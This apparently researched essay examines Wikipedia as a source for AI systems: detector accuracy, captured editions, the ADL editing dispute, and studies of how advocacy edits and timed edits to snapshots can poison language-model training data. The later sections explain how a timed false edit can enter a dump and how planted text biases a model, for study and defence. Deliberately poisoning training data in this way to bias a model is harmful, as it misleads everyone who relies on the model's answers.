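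Four widely used detectors were more than 93% accurate on whole articles in English. On the smaller tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors that the team trained on the same kind of text were roughly 80 to 92% accurate on paragraphs and summaries, but only about 65% accurate on single sentences.

One of the four, Binoculars, was also one of the two tools Brooks and colleagues used, so their minimum estimate probably missed a good deal of AI-assisted writing. The test passages came from models that are now old, including GPT-4o, and detectors have to keep up with each new model.

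Even 90% accuracy would be too low to justify automatic deletion. If AI wrote 150 of 1,000 new pages, a detector that classified 90% of each kind correctly would flag 135 AI pages and 85 human-written ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

林 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news site, in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, that even a very high AI-detector score is not valid grounds for speedy deletion on Wikipedia. Under the cleanup project's guide, volunteers use suspicious wording only as a reason to look closer. They then open the cited sources, check the editor's other recent additions, and talk to the editor before assuming bad faith.

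Ellia Lebleu, one of the project's founders, said in an interview published by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 21 October 2026 that volunteers used to look mainly for stock phrases. They now also check edit histories and whether each source supports the sentence it follows, because a model may cite a real source but misreport it. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, the German and French sources in an AI-written passage were real but off-topic, and the French one was about a different species.

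Readers assume that somebody read the source in a footnote, but detectors can't check whether anyone did. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, told Wiki Education that he found a sourcing failure in every flagged student text he examined.

A Wikidata statement such as "occupation: hydrologist" looks the same whether a person, a conventional bot or a language model added it, so patrollers can judge it only by the account, the pattern of its edits and the references.

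### Why AI text can't confirm an AI's answer

A second source strengthens a claim only if it could have disagreed with the first. Suppose a page written with reasonable care is ten times as likely to contain a claim when it is true as when it is false, and the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 10. One such page makes the odds even, and a second, written independently, raises them to 10 to 1, or about 91%. If a language model wrote the second page from the first, it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. The odds should then stay even, but a program that treats the pages as independent will still calculate 91%.

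This could happen in an identity check involving the two Ruth Calders. A news site that relies on AI-written text confuses them and reports that the software-firm owner has advised the government on river defences. An editor adds the claim to her Wikidata item and cites the site. When a newsroom's AI system later checks an email from her, it finds that the item and the article agree, but this isn't independent evidence because the item repeats the article's mistake. If the editor hadn't cited the site, the system couldn't have discovered that the claim came from there.

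The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. According to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Truong (2026) announced in November, in *IA et faux médias*, that Next and Wikimédia France, the French Wikimedia association, would give volunteers a moderation tool aimed at these sites. A statement that cites such a site can still be true, and some of the sites may have employed journalists when editors first cited them. But a program that measures reliability by counting references would get misleading results.

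Huang and colleagues tested how answers change when a model has only rewritten the sources. They made more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions from news articles and let models look up the answers in either the original articles or versions that another model had revised. GPT-4o-mini's revisions made little difference, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's clearly lowered accuracy. One original article reported that France's President Macron had questioned how Ukrainians were expected to protect Kharkiv. The revised version put Macron and the United Kingdom into one vaguer sentence, and a model then attributed the question to the United Kingdom. Such errors are damaging for software that has to work out who said or did something. The newer Gemini 3 lost less information, so the problem may shrink.

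The translation exception in the March rule can let in similar mistakes. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes how OKA, a nonprofit that pays translators, responded to errors that AI had introduced. OKA now requires its translators to run each draft through a second model, which compares it with the original article. The second model can find a sentence that has no counterpart in the original, but both models may overlook the same error. If the original article was wrong, a perfect translation repeats the error and makes it look as though editors in two languages agree.

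### Whether chatbots reduce editing

This checking depends on volunteers who have the time and want to do it. Most editors start as readers, so if chatbots answer questions that people would otherwise have taken to Wikipedia, fewer people may start editing. Human traffic has fallen by 8%, according to Kitson's report, and Wales called the drop "meaningful" but "not a disaster".

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia's views and edits in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*. They took 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020 and asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to write an encyclopedia entry for each title. They treated articles that closely resembled the model's version as ones ChatGPT could replace, and used the rest as a comparison. They then compared how the two groups' views and edits changed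 between the year before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the year after.

Replaceable articles up to six months old clearly received fewer views than the comparison predicted, by about 29,000 a month. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but the margin of error runs from 14 fewer to about no difference. Among articles older than ten months, the difference in edits disappeared.

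The team called the evidence on edits suggestive but inconclusive. The gap opened because people edited and read the comparison articles more after the launch, while activity on the replaceable articles hardly changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so many of the articles it couldn't imitate must have been about recent events, and a busy year for news could have caused part of the gap.

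An earlier study of Wikipedia as a whole, by Reeves, Yin and Simperl, found no significant drop in activity after ChatGPT's launch. Huang and colleagues found that views of some scientific subjects fell slightly in the second half of 2024, but couldn't attribute the decline to AI.

Lyu and colleagues counted edits to articles rather than new editors, so they could have missed a slow fall in recruitment. They warned that editors may react later than readers. Their data end in November 2023, about six months before Google began showing the American public AI Overviews above its search results.

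Newcomers also leave for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Earlier research cited by Trokhymovych and colleagues found that people whose first edits are reverted are less likely to stay, and the risk scores direct patrollers disproportionately to new and unregistered users. The March rule gives volunteers another reason to question unfamiliar contributors, including those who write their own text but use words associated with AI, such as "crucial".

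## Croatian Wikipedia and other cases of organised control

The defences against vandalism depend on a project's experienced volunteers wanting its articles to be right. But for about a decade, the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia slanted its articles and blocked people who objected. This is capture, meaning lasting control of a project's content or rules by a group with its own agenda. A captured article can still describe the right person, cite sources and remain in place for years.

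### How a few administrators held an encyclopedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia governs itself and chooses its own administrators. English Wikipedia has about 840 administrators who can check one another. The Croatian edition has 13, and fewer than 500 of its accounts have been active in the past month.

In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment of the Croatian edition by an outside disinformation expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian who remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. The assessment found that ideologically driven users had dominated the project (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*, *The Signpost*). The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* says the group had control from 2011 to 2020. The assessment described the group's members as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers,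 and political allies".

Their leader, an administrator known as Kubura, used sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that let one person pose as several. An editor who took part in the later vote to ban him described "an army of socks" and harsh crackdowns on dissent inside the project.

Blocks and sockpuppets reinforce each other. Suppose 25 regular editors vote on a new administrator, who needs two-thirds of the votes, and ten of the editors belong to the group. Their candidate gets 40% and loses. If the group blocks eight opponents or drives them away, it has ten of 17 votes, or 59%, still short of two-thirds. Five sockpuppets bring that to 15 of 22, or 68%, and the candidate wins. The group now has one more administrator who can block people before the next vote.

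The group used that control to shape articles on recent history and the people in it. Articles played down the UN war crimes convictions of Croatians who had fought in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. The articles also relied on biased sources and sympathetically portrayed the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi puppet state, and its Ustaše movement. Critics complained in 2013 that the article on Jasenovac, the concentration camp where the Ustaše murdered tens of thousands of people, called it a collection and labour camp. Croatia's education minister told pupils that year to use the English edition instead.

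A program looking up a convicted commander in such an edition would probably have found the right man, with the right birthplace and rank. But it would have got his conviction wrong, which is the fact a bank or newsroom would most want.

### Why correction took until 2020

Wikipedia editors complained about the Croatian administrators from around 2007, and newspapers did from 2010. Outsiders could do little, because the blocked editors had no vote in the Croatian edition and most volunteers elsewhere couldn't read the articles. The remaining option was a "request for comment", an open discussion on the site where volunteers from all Wikimedia projects settle shared problems. The expert wrote that this process had evidently failed, and called the lack of an alternative a significant weakness in how the volunteers and the Foundation govern the projects.

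The expert also blamed the split into separate editions. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers understand one another, but from 2003 each language got its own Wikipedia alongside the older Serbo-Croatian one. Editors could then choose an edition that matched their politics, so an article on the 1990s wars lost the people most likely to object to it. The expert proposed that the communities choose administrators jointly and explore merging the editions again. A reader commented under Smallbones's article that Croatian and Serbian are separate languages, and that earlier attempts to make them one were political. A merger meant to weaken nationalist editors could therefore give them a grievance.

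Volunteers from across Wikimedia ended the group's hold in November 2020, when they voted to ban Kubura from every project. The Foundation was still planning its assessment at the time, and the expert started work the following February, although The Record credits the Foundation with the ban. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's global head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". Former editors came back and began rewriting articles. The expert warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

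### Chinese Wikipedia, where the Foundation acted first

Three months after that assessment, the Foundation removed people from Chinese Wikipedia without waiting for a vote. It banned seven users and took special powers away from 12 more, according to The Next Web's *Why Wikimedia banned seven Chinese based editors for ‘infiltration’* (2021). The Foundation had investigated the Wikimedians of Mainland China, an unofficial group of about 300 people.

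The Foundation's main reason was safety. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) quotes its warning about "infiltration of Wikimedia systems, including positions with access to personally identifiable information". A few trusted volunteers can see the network addresses behind accounts, which help them catch people secretly using several accounts. The same data could help somebody find an anonymous editor in Hong Kong, where a national security law has made some political speech a crime since 2020. Earlier reports had described users organising votes outside the site to elect mainland administrators.

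The Foundation said the editors had promoted "the aims of China" as the editors understood them. A volunteer who sincerely shares Beijing's view of Hong Kong could fit that description without any order from the Chinese government, which makes the charge easier to support and harder to rebut.

Techyan, an editor who helped build the group, had planned to speak at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, about how well the group was doing despite government restrictions. The Foundation cancelled the talk and banned him weeks later, he told Fast Company Middle East. On its own page, the group described its main work as helping newcomers edit and promoting Wikipedia inside China, which has blocked the site since 2019, The Record reported.

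The community could not weigh these accounts against each other, because the Foundation withheld its evidence. Maggie Dennis, the vice-president who announced the measures, apologised in advance for their "ambiguity in certain areas" in *關於2021年9月基金會行動的有關聲明* (2021) and offered to answer questions as far as safety allowed. Publishing the evidence could have exposed the people the Foundation wanted to protect, but without it, anybody who thought the seven were innocent had no way to show it. The edition also lost some of its most experienced mainland editors, who were already scarce because they had to get around the block to take part. Their removal may have tilted its articles the other way.

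The Foundation used the same power again on 30 March 2026, when it banned six highly active editors and administrators of Serbian Wikipedia from all its projects after controversy over reported political bias, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026).

### Taiwan as a state and as a province

Most of what the Croatian administrators wrote about the Ustaše was false. Taiwan is a harder case because editors who change its description can each cite a government that agrees with them.

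The BBC reported in October 2019 that Google and Siri called Taiwan a state in East Asia, but for a time in September had called it a province of the People's Republic of China. Editors had been changing Wikipedia's description back and forth, sometimes several times a day, and the assistants repeated whichever version they had picked up. The BBC also counted nearly 1,600 slanted edits across 22 politically sensitive articles. It could not establish who had made them or whether anyone had organised them.

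Wikidata's statements can represent some disagreements of this kind. For example, they could record that one government regards Taiwan as a province and another recognises it as a state. An item's description can't do this because it is a single short phrase without a reference. Descriptions are meant to distinguish items with the same name, but when software shows one as the answer to "What is Taiwan?", it amounts to a judgement on sovereignty.

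Taiwan's QID stayed Q865 whatever the description said, so a program that only needed to match the name to an item would still have worked. But someone still had to decide what the item covers, since Wikidata has a separate item for the island, and the government in Taipei also rules other islands.

Official sources don't settle how to describe Taiwan. The international standard for country codes, which banks and shipping firms use, gives Taiwan its own code, TW, but lists it as "Taiwan, Province of China", following United Nations usage. About a dozen governments recognise the state that rules Taiwan, many others deal with it without recognising it, and Beijing claims the island. Calling Taiwan a "state" or a "province" takes a side, and some people on both sides would also object to "disputed territory". An assistant can report who holds which view, but a form with one "country" box allows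 only one answer.

### The Anti-Defamation League's charge

The longest dispute of this kind on English Wikipedia is about Israel and the Palestinians. In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Editing for Hate*. The ADL alleged that at least 30 editors had worked together to slant articles by playing up criticism of Israel and playing down Palestinian violence and antisemitism. By its count, they had made more than a million edits to over 10,000 articles. It also found that Arabic Wikipedia's articles on Hamas, the group that attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, glorified the group.

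Some of its examples directly concern identity. Samir Kuntar took part in a 1979 attack in the Israeli city of Nahariya that killed several people. Edits to his article removed citations for his murder conviction and his designation as a terrorist by the United States, and added his claim that he was innocent of some charges. On the Hamas article, an editor moved the sentence saying that several governments class the group as terrorist from the start of the second paragraph to near the end of the fourth. The sentence is still in the article, but software that reads only an article's opening lines, as the Wikipedia tool in Erenrich's test did, would now miss it.

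ADL also compared its 30 suspects statistically with three other groups of 30. It had found the suspects by measuring how little time passed between their edits on pages about Israel, Jews or Palestinians.

| Measure | Suspected editors | Most active on the Israel–Hamas war article | Most active on China–US relations | Random very active editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion messages naming another member, past year | 1,012 | 234 | 36 | 6 |
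| Edits within an hour of another member's on the same page, ten years | 71,855 | 45,925 | 4,961 | 486 |
| The same, past year | 19,605 | 16,063 | 815 | 42 |

The second and third rows are weak evidence of a conspiracy. ADL chose the group because its members edited close together in time, so they were bound to score highly on that measure. They were also more than twice as active as the other groups, which by itself produces more edits close together. Compared with the editors of the war article, they made at least twice as many edits but only about 1.6 times as many within an hour of one another. If both figures count the same edits, a given edit by the group was less likely to fall within an hour of a colleague's than one by the war article's editors.

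The messages are better evidence that the 30 knew one another, though editors post them on public discussion pages, which exist for that purpose. ADL also found that members voting on whether to keep or delete an article agreed 90% of the time, compared with 68% among the war article's editors. Shared opinions could explain that as well as a shared plan could. ADL noted that some members edited for six to eight hours at a stretch and asked whether somebody was paying them, but said it couldn't know.

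ADL published a follow-up report, *Damage Done*, in October 2026. Coordinated activity had fallen by about 95% since the first report, according to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), but 19 accounts, eight from the original group and 11 new, were still slanting articles in less conspicuous ways. In six prominent articles, ADL found that 91% of one banned editor's work remained. It also found that the newer accounts had made the latest edit on about six in ten of the 229 articles that at least two of the accounts had edited.

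The 91% should be compared with how much of an ordinary long-serving editor's work survives on the same six articles. The latest edit to an article may have changed only a comma, so it doesn't show that the editor wrote the whole text. ADL describes the new methods as more defensible under Wikipedia's rules, which makes it hard to say what finding would count against the charge.

The individual edits are more persuasive than the totals because anyone can open the old version of an article and judge whether a cut was reasonable. The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* describes the removal in November 2023 of about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war, including forensic evidence of atrocities on 7 October. According to ADL, the article now mentions the atrocities only briefly, as reported claims.

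### What the arbitrators ruled

English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of up to 15 experienced editors, rules on misconduct cases that other volunteers can't settle. It has found organised campaigning on both sides of this conflict.

In January 2024 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee concluded that one or more banned editors had, since at least October 2023, been asking others to make edits and join discussions "to promote a pro-Israel point of view" (Wikipedia, *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*, 2024). It banned three editors involved (Wikipedia, *Arbitration Committee*). In April 2025 it banned two others for misconduct outside the site, after reading a 244-page dossier on a Wikipedia channel that the advocacy group Tech for Palestine ran on the chat service Discord. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reported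 that some editors called that decision "toothless" and slow. The dossier is much stronger evidence of coordination than the timing of edits, because it concerns what people arranged with each other.

The largest case ended in January 2025, when the committee barred eight editors from the whole topic. The Jerusalem Post describes six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. Their offences included insults, repeatedly undoing others' work and misrepresenting sources. The committee also created a restriction that administrators can place on people who edit about little else, even if they have broken no rule. Under it, no more than a third of a person's edits in a 30-day period may be to pages on the conflict (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*).

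None of these rulings decided what the articles should say, because the committee judges conduct and leaves content to discussion among editors. It does so partly because few people would want 15 pseudonymous volunteers to decide the history of the Middle East. A ban therefore doesn't start a review of the banned person's work. ADL's complaint that nobody systematically reviewed the edits is plausible because no one is responsible for doing so.

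Historians had already run into the same limit. Shira Klein of Chapman University and a colleague argued in 2023 that a group of editors had distorted the history of the Holocaust in Poland. After the committee ruled on the case, Klein said in Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth* that the ruling's message was "there’s no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it". The committee did confirm that manipulating sources is a matter of conduct, which partly answers her because it can punish an editor who misquotes a book. But it still has to catch the editor, and somebody else has to correct the article.

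### Replies to the charge

The Foundation condemned antisemitism and called the conclusions of the 2025 report troubling and flawed, according to WLS-AM (2025). It had criticised a similar 2024 report more bluntly, saying the report lacked the references and links needed to support its findings. The Signpost (2024) said that volunteers had been making many of the 2024 report's proposed improvements for decades, and that others would threaten editors' safety.

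Both objections bear on ADL's latest demands, which are that the Foundation verify the identities of people who edit sensitive topics and end anonymous editing. These changes would make sockpuppets much harder to run and might have shortened the Croatian affair. They would also create a store of real names like the one the Foundation feared losing control of in the Chinese case, on a subject where editors on both sides face harassment.

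ADL is a party to the dispute as well as an investigator. In June 2024 Wikipedia's editors classed it as an unreliable source on Israel and Zionism. Its chief executive says that several leaders of that effort were among the editors the committee later sanctioned. Some years earlier, ADL staff had themselves edited Wikipedia, including entries about ADL. The Forward's *ADL may have violated Wikipedia rules* reported that editors who discussed this tended to think it broke the spirit of the rules but not the letter. Tech for Palestine responded to ADL in November 2026 with *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia*, which accuses ADL and its allies, including members of Congress, of exposing editors and pressing the Foundation to change its rules. Tech for Palestine also has a stake in the dispute, since the Discord channel was its own.

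Open campaigners are easier to catch than people in a private chat. In June 2026 editors indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has long accused the site of left-wing bias. They banned him for "canvassing", or calling on followers elsewhere to influence the site, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. If he had asked the same people in private, editors might never have known. Sanger denies canvassing. He told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, that the ban was punishment for an initiative to protect "currently disfavoured views", including pro-Israel ones.

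*The colonization of Wikipedia* (2022), by researchers outside this conflict, compared opposing camps in edit wars, in which people repeatedly undo each other's changes, across English Wikipedia. It found that the winning camps had far more biased editing habits than the camps they defeated. This is evidence against the view that persistent argument makes articles neutral, though it doesn't tell us which camp prevailed on Israel.

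### Why checks for vandalism let captured pages through

The software that scores edits for risk was trained on volunteers' reverts, but in an edition controlled by an organised group, the administrators revert the corrections. A program trained on Croatian Wikipedia in 2015 could have learned to flag edits that added a war crimes conviction. These programs also give lower risk scores to edits from long-serving accounts, which the Croatian administrators had.

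A one-day waiting period would have stopped the false report of Sam Altman's death, but not the Croatian articles, which stayed up for years. Reference checks also miss these articles if the references are real and the fault lies in which books the editors cited or which paragraph they cut.

ADL advises AI companies to leave out contested topics and articles with a disputed-neutrality tag unless they can verify the content. Daniel Kelley, who heads its technology centre, told Jewish Insider (2025) that ADL was "not advocating for the abandonment of Wikipedia". The tag is useful on English Wikipedia because an article's opponents can usually add one. On an edition controlled by an organised group, administrators can remove the tag and block whoever added it, so the lack of a tag doesn't show that an article is uncontroversial.

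Comparing language editions is a better way to detect capture. Software that compared the Croatian article on a convicted commander with the English one would have found two very different accounts of his trial, and could have referred the difference to a person instead of choosing one account. The comparison takes little work, since Wikidata already links the articles. It fails when one edition is a translation of the other, and it would raise constant alarms about Taiwan, where the editions differ because their readers have different views.

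## An experiment on how a few edits change a language model

ADL's advice that AI companies leave out contested Wikipedia articles assumes that slanted articles affect what language models learn. In June 2026, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck tested something close to that assumption in *Small edits, large models*. They studied real edits by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on other subjects. The group had made 125 such edits on 115 pages. The subjects included McDonald's, the late US senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank, according to the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*.

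### How to estimate what one text taught a model

A language model learns by predicting text. After each batch of passages, software measures the model's error and adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced that error. The gradient gives this direction. Later adjustments add to earlier ones, and the finished model contains no record of which passage caused which change. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate, after training, how much each training text contributed to a given output.

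The direct way to measure a text's effect on a model is to train the model again without that text and see what changes. This takes a full training run for each text, which is too expensive for a large model, so Brazilek's team used two methods that estimate the effect.

TrackStar, a method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), needs only the finished model. It calculates the gradients that a training text and a question would each produce, and scores how closely they point the same way. A high score means that learning from the text would push the model in much the same direction as learning the question, but the text may not contain the answer. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact, and that some of TrackStar's top-ranked texts only reinforced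 a name or a common type of answer.

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, follows the training itself. Each text starts with a weight of 1. The program saves the model's state during training, then works backwards from the final error to calculate how that error would have responded to a slightly different weight for each text. Removing a text means reducing its weight from 1 to 0, so the program extends the slope in a straight line:

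predicted rise in error if text *i* is removed ≈ −(slope of the error with respect to the weight of text *i*)

With a slope of −0.003, for example, removing the text should raise the error by 0.003. The straight line is a good approximation. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data from a model with two billion parameters, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured errors. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the software that Brazilek's team used, compared both methods on an older model, GPT-2, by retraining it 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.98 and TrackStar 0.18, so the MAGIC results are much more reliable.

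However, MAGIC requires access to the whole training run. Meta published only the finished Llama models, so outsiders can apply it only to fine-tuning, the extra training they do themselves.

### The design and the results

For TrackStar, the team used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They paired each of 36 of the group's sections with another section of the same article, such as one on company history or store locations, to control for how popular and how well written the article was. They scored the 72 sections against 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

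For MAGIC, they fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The order of the training texts affects the scores, so the team repeated the work with five random orders, or seeds, for each set of questions.

| Method | Texts compared | Result on animal-welfare questions | Result on general questions |
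|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 edited sections, 36 others from the same articles | Edits were 68% of the top five | Edits were 52% of the top five |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.2 1B | 118 edited passages, 118 random ones | All of the top ten were edits, in every seed | 4 to 6 of the top ten were edits |

By MAGIC's estimate, the average edit influenced the animal-welfare questions more than the average random passage did, and this gap was 6 to 30 times larger than the gap on the general questions. The gap on the animal-welfare questions was still small, at about 0.003 units of error per text, or a difference of roughly 0.3% in how well the model predicted the questions. The edits also had a tiny but statistically detectable effect on the general questions in four of the five seeds, so the team's conclusion of "no effect on unrelated queries" is slightly too strong.

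To validate the MAGIC scores, the team left out groups of texts, retrained the model and checked whether the error changed as predicted. They did this with five groups in each of the ten runs, and the predicted order of the five results matched the real one every time. Five results can fall in only 120 orders, so a single run would match by luck about once in 120 times, not less than once in 10²³ as the paper gives, but ten perfect matches in ten runs are still convincing.

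The team also fine-tuned one model on the group's passages alone and another on the random passages alone, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. On the animal-welfare text, the first model scored 8.4 and the second 12.4, while the original model scored 11.9. Brazilek and colleagues call this text "held-out" in their abstract, meaning that the model had not trained on it, but in their methods section they describe testing each model on the same two sets of passages used for training. If so, part of the improvement is memorisation.

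The edits that most often reached the top ten contained specific, dated facts, such as a restaurant owner's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and a charity's complaint that it was moving too slowly. Brief statements of a politician's position ranked lower. This is mildly worrying for identity checks, because an invented appointment with a named office and a year can be just as specific.

### From a fine-tuned model to a chatbot's answer

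Almost any text about animal welfare should influence answers to questions about animal welfare more than random Wikipedia passages do, so the perfect top ten is less surprising than it looks. The team acknowledges that it would need animal-welfare text by other writers to separate the effect of the group's framing from that of the subject. TrackStar's comparison within articles was fairer. Oddly, though many of the paired sections covered the subjects of the general questions, TrackStar ranked them no higher than chance on those questions.

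The published sample questions also come without answers, and some are only search phrases, such as "Restaurant F animal welfare". The scores therefore seem to measure how well the model predicted a question's wording. A model trained on more passages linking restaurants to animal welfare will predict that phrase better, whatever it would say about the restaurant. The paper's subtitle describes its evidence as being about "LLM values", but the team never asked a model whether keeping hens in cages is acceptable, before or after the training, and it acknowledges that it measured prediction, not conversation.

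Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the edits have already shaped the leading chatbots, because they estimate that the effect would be only two to five times smaller in a much larger model. They compare the 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that might be used to train such a model with the roughly one trillion used for Llama 3.2 1B. But the influence they measured came from fine-tuning, where the group's edits made up half of the text.

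Their share of ordinary training data is tiny. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) built a training set from English Wikipedia that equals about 0.09% of the tokens used for OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The 115 pages are about 0.0016% of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles, so even counting each page in full, they would make up about 15 of every billion training tokens. If developers showed the model Wikipedia nine times as often as other text, as the team assumes, the figure would be about 130.

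Influence doesn't have to shrink in proportion to a text's share of the training data, because a model can learn a rare claim from a few passages if nothing contradicts it. The team adds that news reports repeat many of the same facts, which would help a model learn them but would also mean it could have learned them without the edits. Later training can also weaken an influence. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over another in the training data of small models. After further training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, but one about ten times larger kept less than 15%.

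The researchers also have a stake in the result. Gnauck belongs to Pro-Animal Wikipedians, Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, and the paper recommends Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI. The researchers disclose their affiliations, and they took more care than was required by repeating the test with five seeds. But the paper replaces most names with labels such as "Restaurant A", and the edits are available only on request, so readers can't easily open the pages and judge them.

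### The same test for identity facts

For an identity check, the useful measurement is how often a model gives the wrong answer about somebody. Gottesman and colleagues have already done much of the groundwork. They labelled the mentions of entities in English Wikipedia with QIDs, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trained 12 small models on the text. A researcher can therefore find the passages about one entity and the point in training at which a model met them. A test could run as follows:

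1. Invent pairs of people who share a name, like the two Ruth Calders, and add short articles about them to the training text. No real person is at risk, and the model can't have heard of them elsewhere.
2. Train some models on the correct articles, some on a version in which one sentence makes the software-firm owner a government adviser, and some on a version with an equally long but harmless addition.
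3. Repeat this with several seeds, and with the false claim in one, five and fifty passages.
4. Ask each model about both women in many wordings, and count the false answers. Check also whether facts about the hydrologist have moved to her namesake.
5. Give the models the usual chatbot training and ask again, with and without access to a correct copy of Wikidata.

The number of passages would probably matter most. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. One false sentence about Douglas Adams would appear alongside thousands of true ones, but one about the younger Calder might be the only sentence on the subject.

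A test on small models could still miss the danger to larger ones. The LMEnt models answered only 7.4% of a standard set of factual questions correctly, though they got 66% right where the subject and the answer often appear together. If one false sentence had no effect on them, that might be because they learn hardly any rare facts, true or false. Larger models learn far more about obscure people, so they would need their own test.

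### Advocacy under Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline is strictest about money. The Wikimedia Foundation requires paid editors to disclose that they are paid. Owners, employees and contractors of a business have a financial conflict when they write about it. Unpaid members of Pro-Animal Wikipedians have no financial conflict, but a charity's employee who wrote about its campaigns would.

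Readers of the LessWrong summary raised another Wikipedia rule, against "meatpuppetry", which forbids recruiting people to influence decisions. A commenter replied that the rule covers recruiting allies to win a dispute or a vote, and doesn't stop anyone from inviting newcomers to work on a subject. That seems the better reading, and nothing in the study suggests that the group votes together.

Neutrality is harder to achieve. Under Wikipedia's policy, articles should cover each aspect of a subject roughly in proportion to how much reliable sources discuss it, so an accurate, well-sourced passage can still break the policy by taking up too much of the page. When Brazilek and colleagues looked for comparison sections, they found that the group's edit made up most of some articles. One supporter argued under the summary that an article on a farm-assurance scheme is more balanced if it covers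 documented abuse. That is true, but the argument applies less obviously to a short biography of a politician that deals mostly with votes on farm animals.

On this evidence, the group is editing in the ordinary way, with a strong point of view. Unlike the Croatian administrators, it doesn't control the rules or block its opponents. Any editor can shorten its passages.

But wanting to influence AI could change how such groups write. *Assert, don't describe*, a guide for animal advocates whose writing may end up in training data, recommends asserting a position in moral vocabulary instead of describing a scene neutrally. It includes Wikipedia edits among the kinds of writing advocates produce. An editor who followed that advice on Wikipedia would be deliberately breaking its neutrality policy. Food companies can also commission this kind of research, and they have larger budgets.

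### Edits timed to a snapshot

The animal-welfare passages can reach training sets because they stay on the page. Three years earlier, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had shown that a false edit doesn't need to stay there to reach them. Developers usually train on the snapshots of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes, not on the live site. Articles were copied into these snapshots on a regular, public schedule, so someone could change an article shortly before it was copied, and the false version would remain in that snapshot after a volunteer had reverted the edit.

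The researchers made no edits themselves. They studied past snapshots and 18 months of public editing records, and found that about a third of reverts came more than an hour after the bad edit. They estimated that well-timed edits could have got into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. Blocks and limits on how fast an account can edit would have kept any real attack well below that. They told Wikimedia before publishing and proposed that it copy the articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted editors' corrections were added. They calculated that a one-day wait would let volunteers catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% in the first five minutes.

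Image collections had a related weakness, and their publishers reacted quickly. Six collections added checksums, digital fingerprints that show whether a picture has changed since the collection came out.

Wikimedia has since changed how it produces its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it stopped the mid-month edition and began publishing a more stable kind of file alongside the old one, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Fewer snapshots mean fewer chances to time an edit, but any error that gets in lasts longer. The new files have stronger checksums, which can confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published but not that the articles were right. The engineers' notes don't mention a random order or a waiting period. The older file of current articles, which many programs still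 use, remains available.

Buyers of Wikimedia's data also get revert-risk scores with Wikipedia articles and, since April 2026, with Wikidata items, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that such signals are not filters, so each AI developer has to decide how to use them. Holding back suspicious versions would stop many timed false edits but do little about a sourced passage that volunteers have read and left in place.

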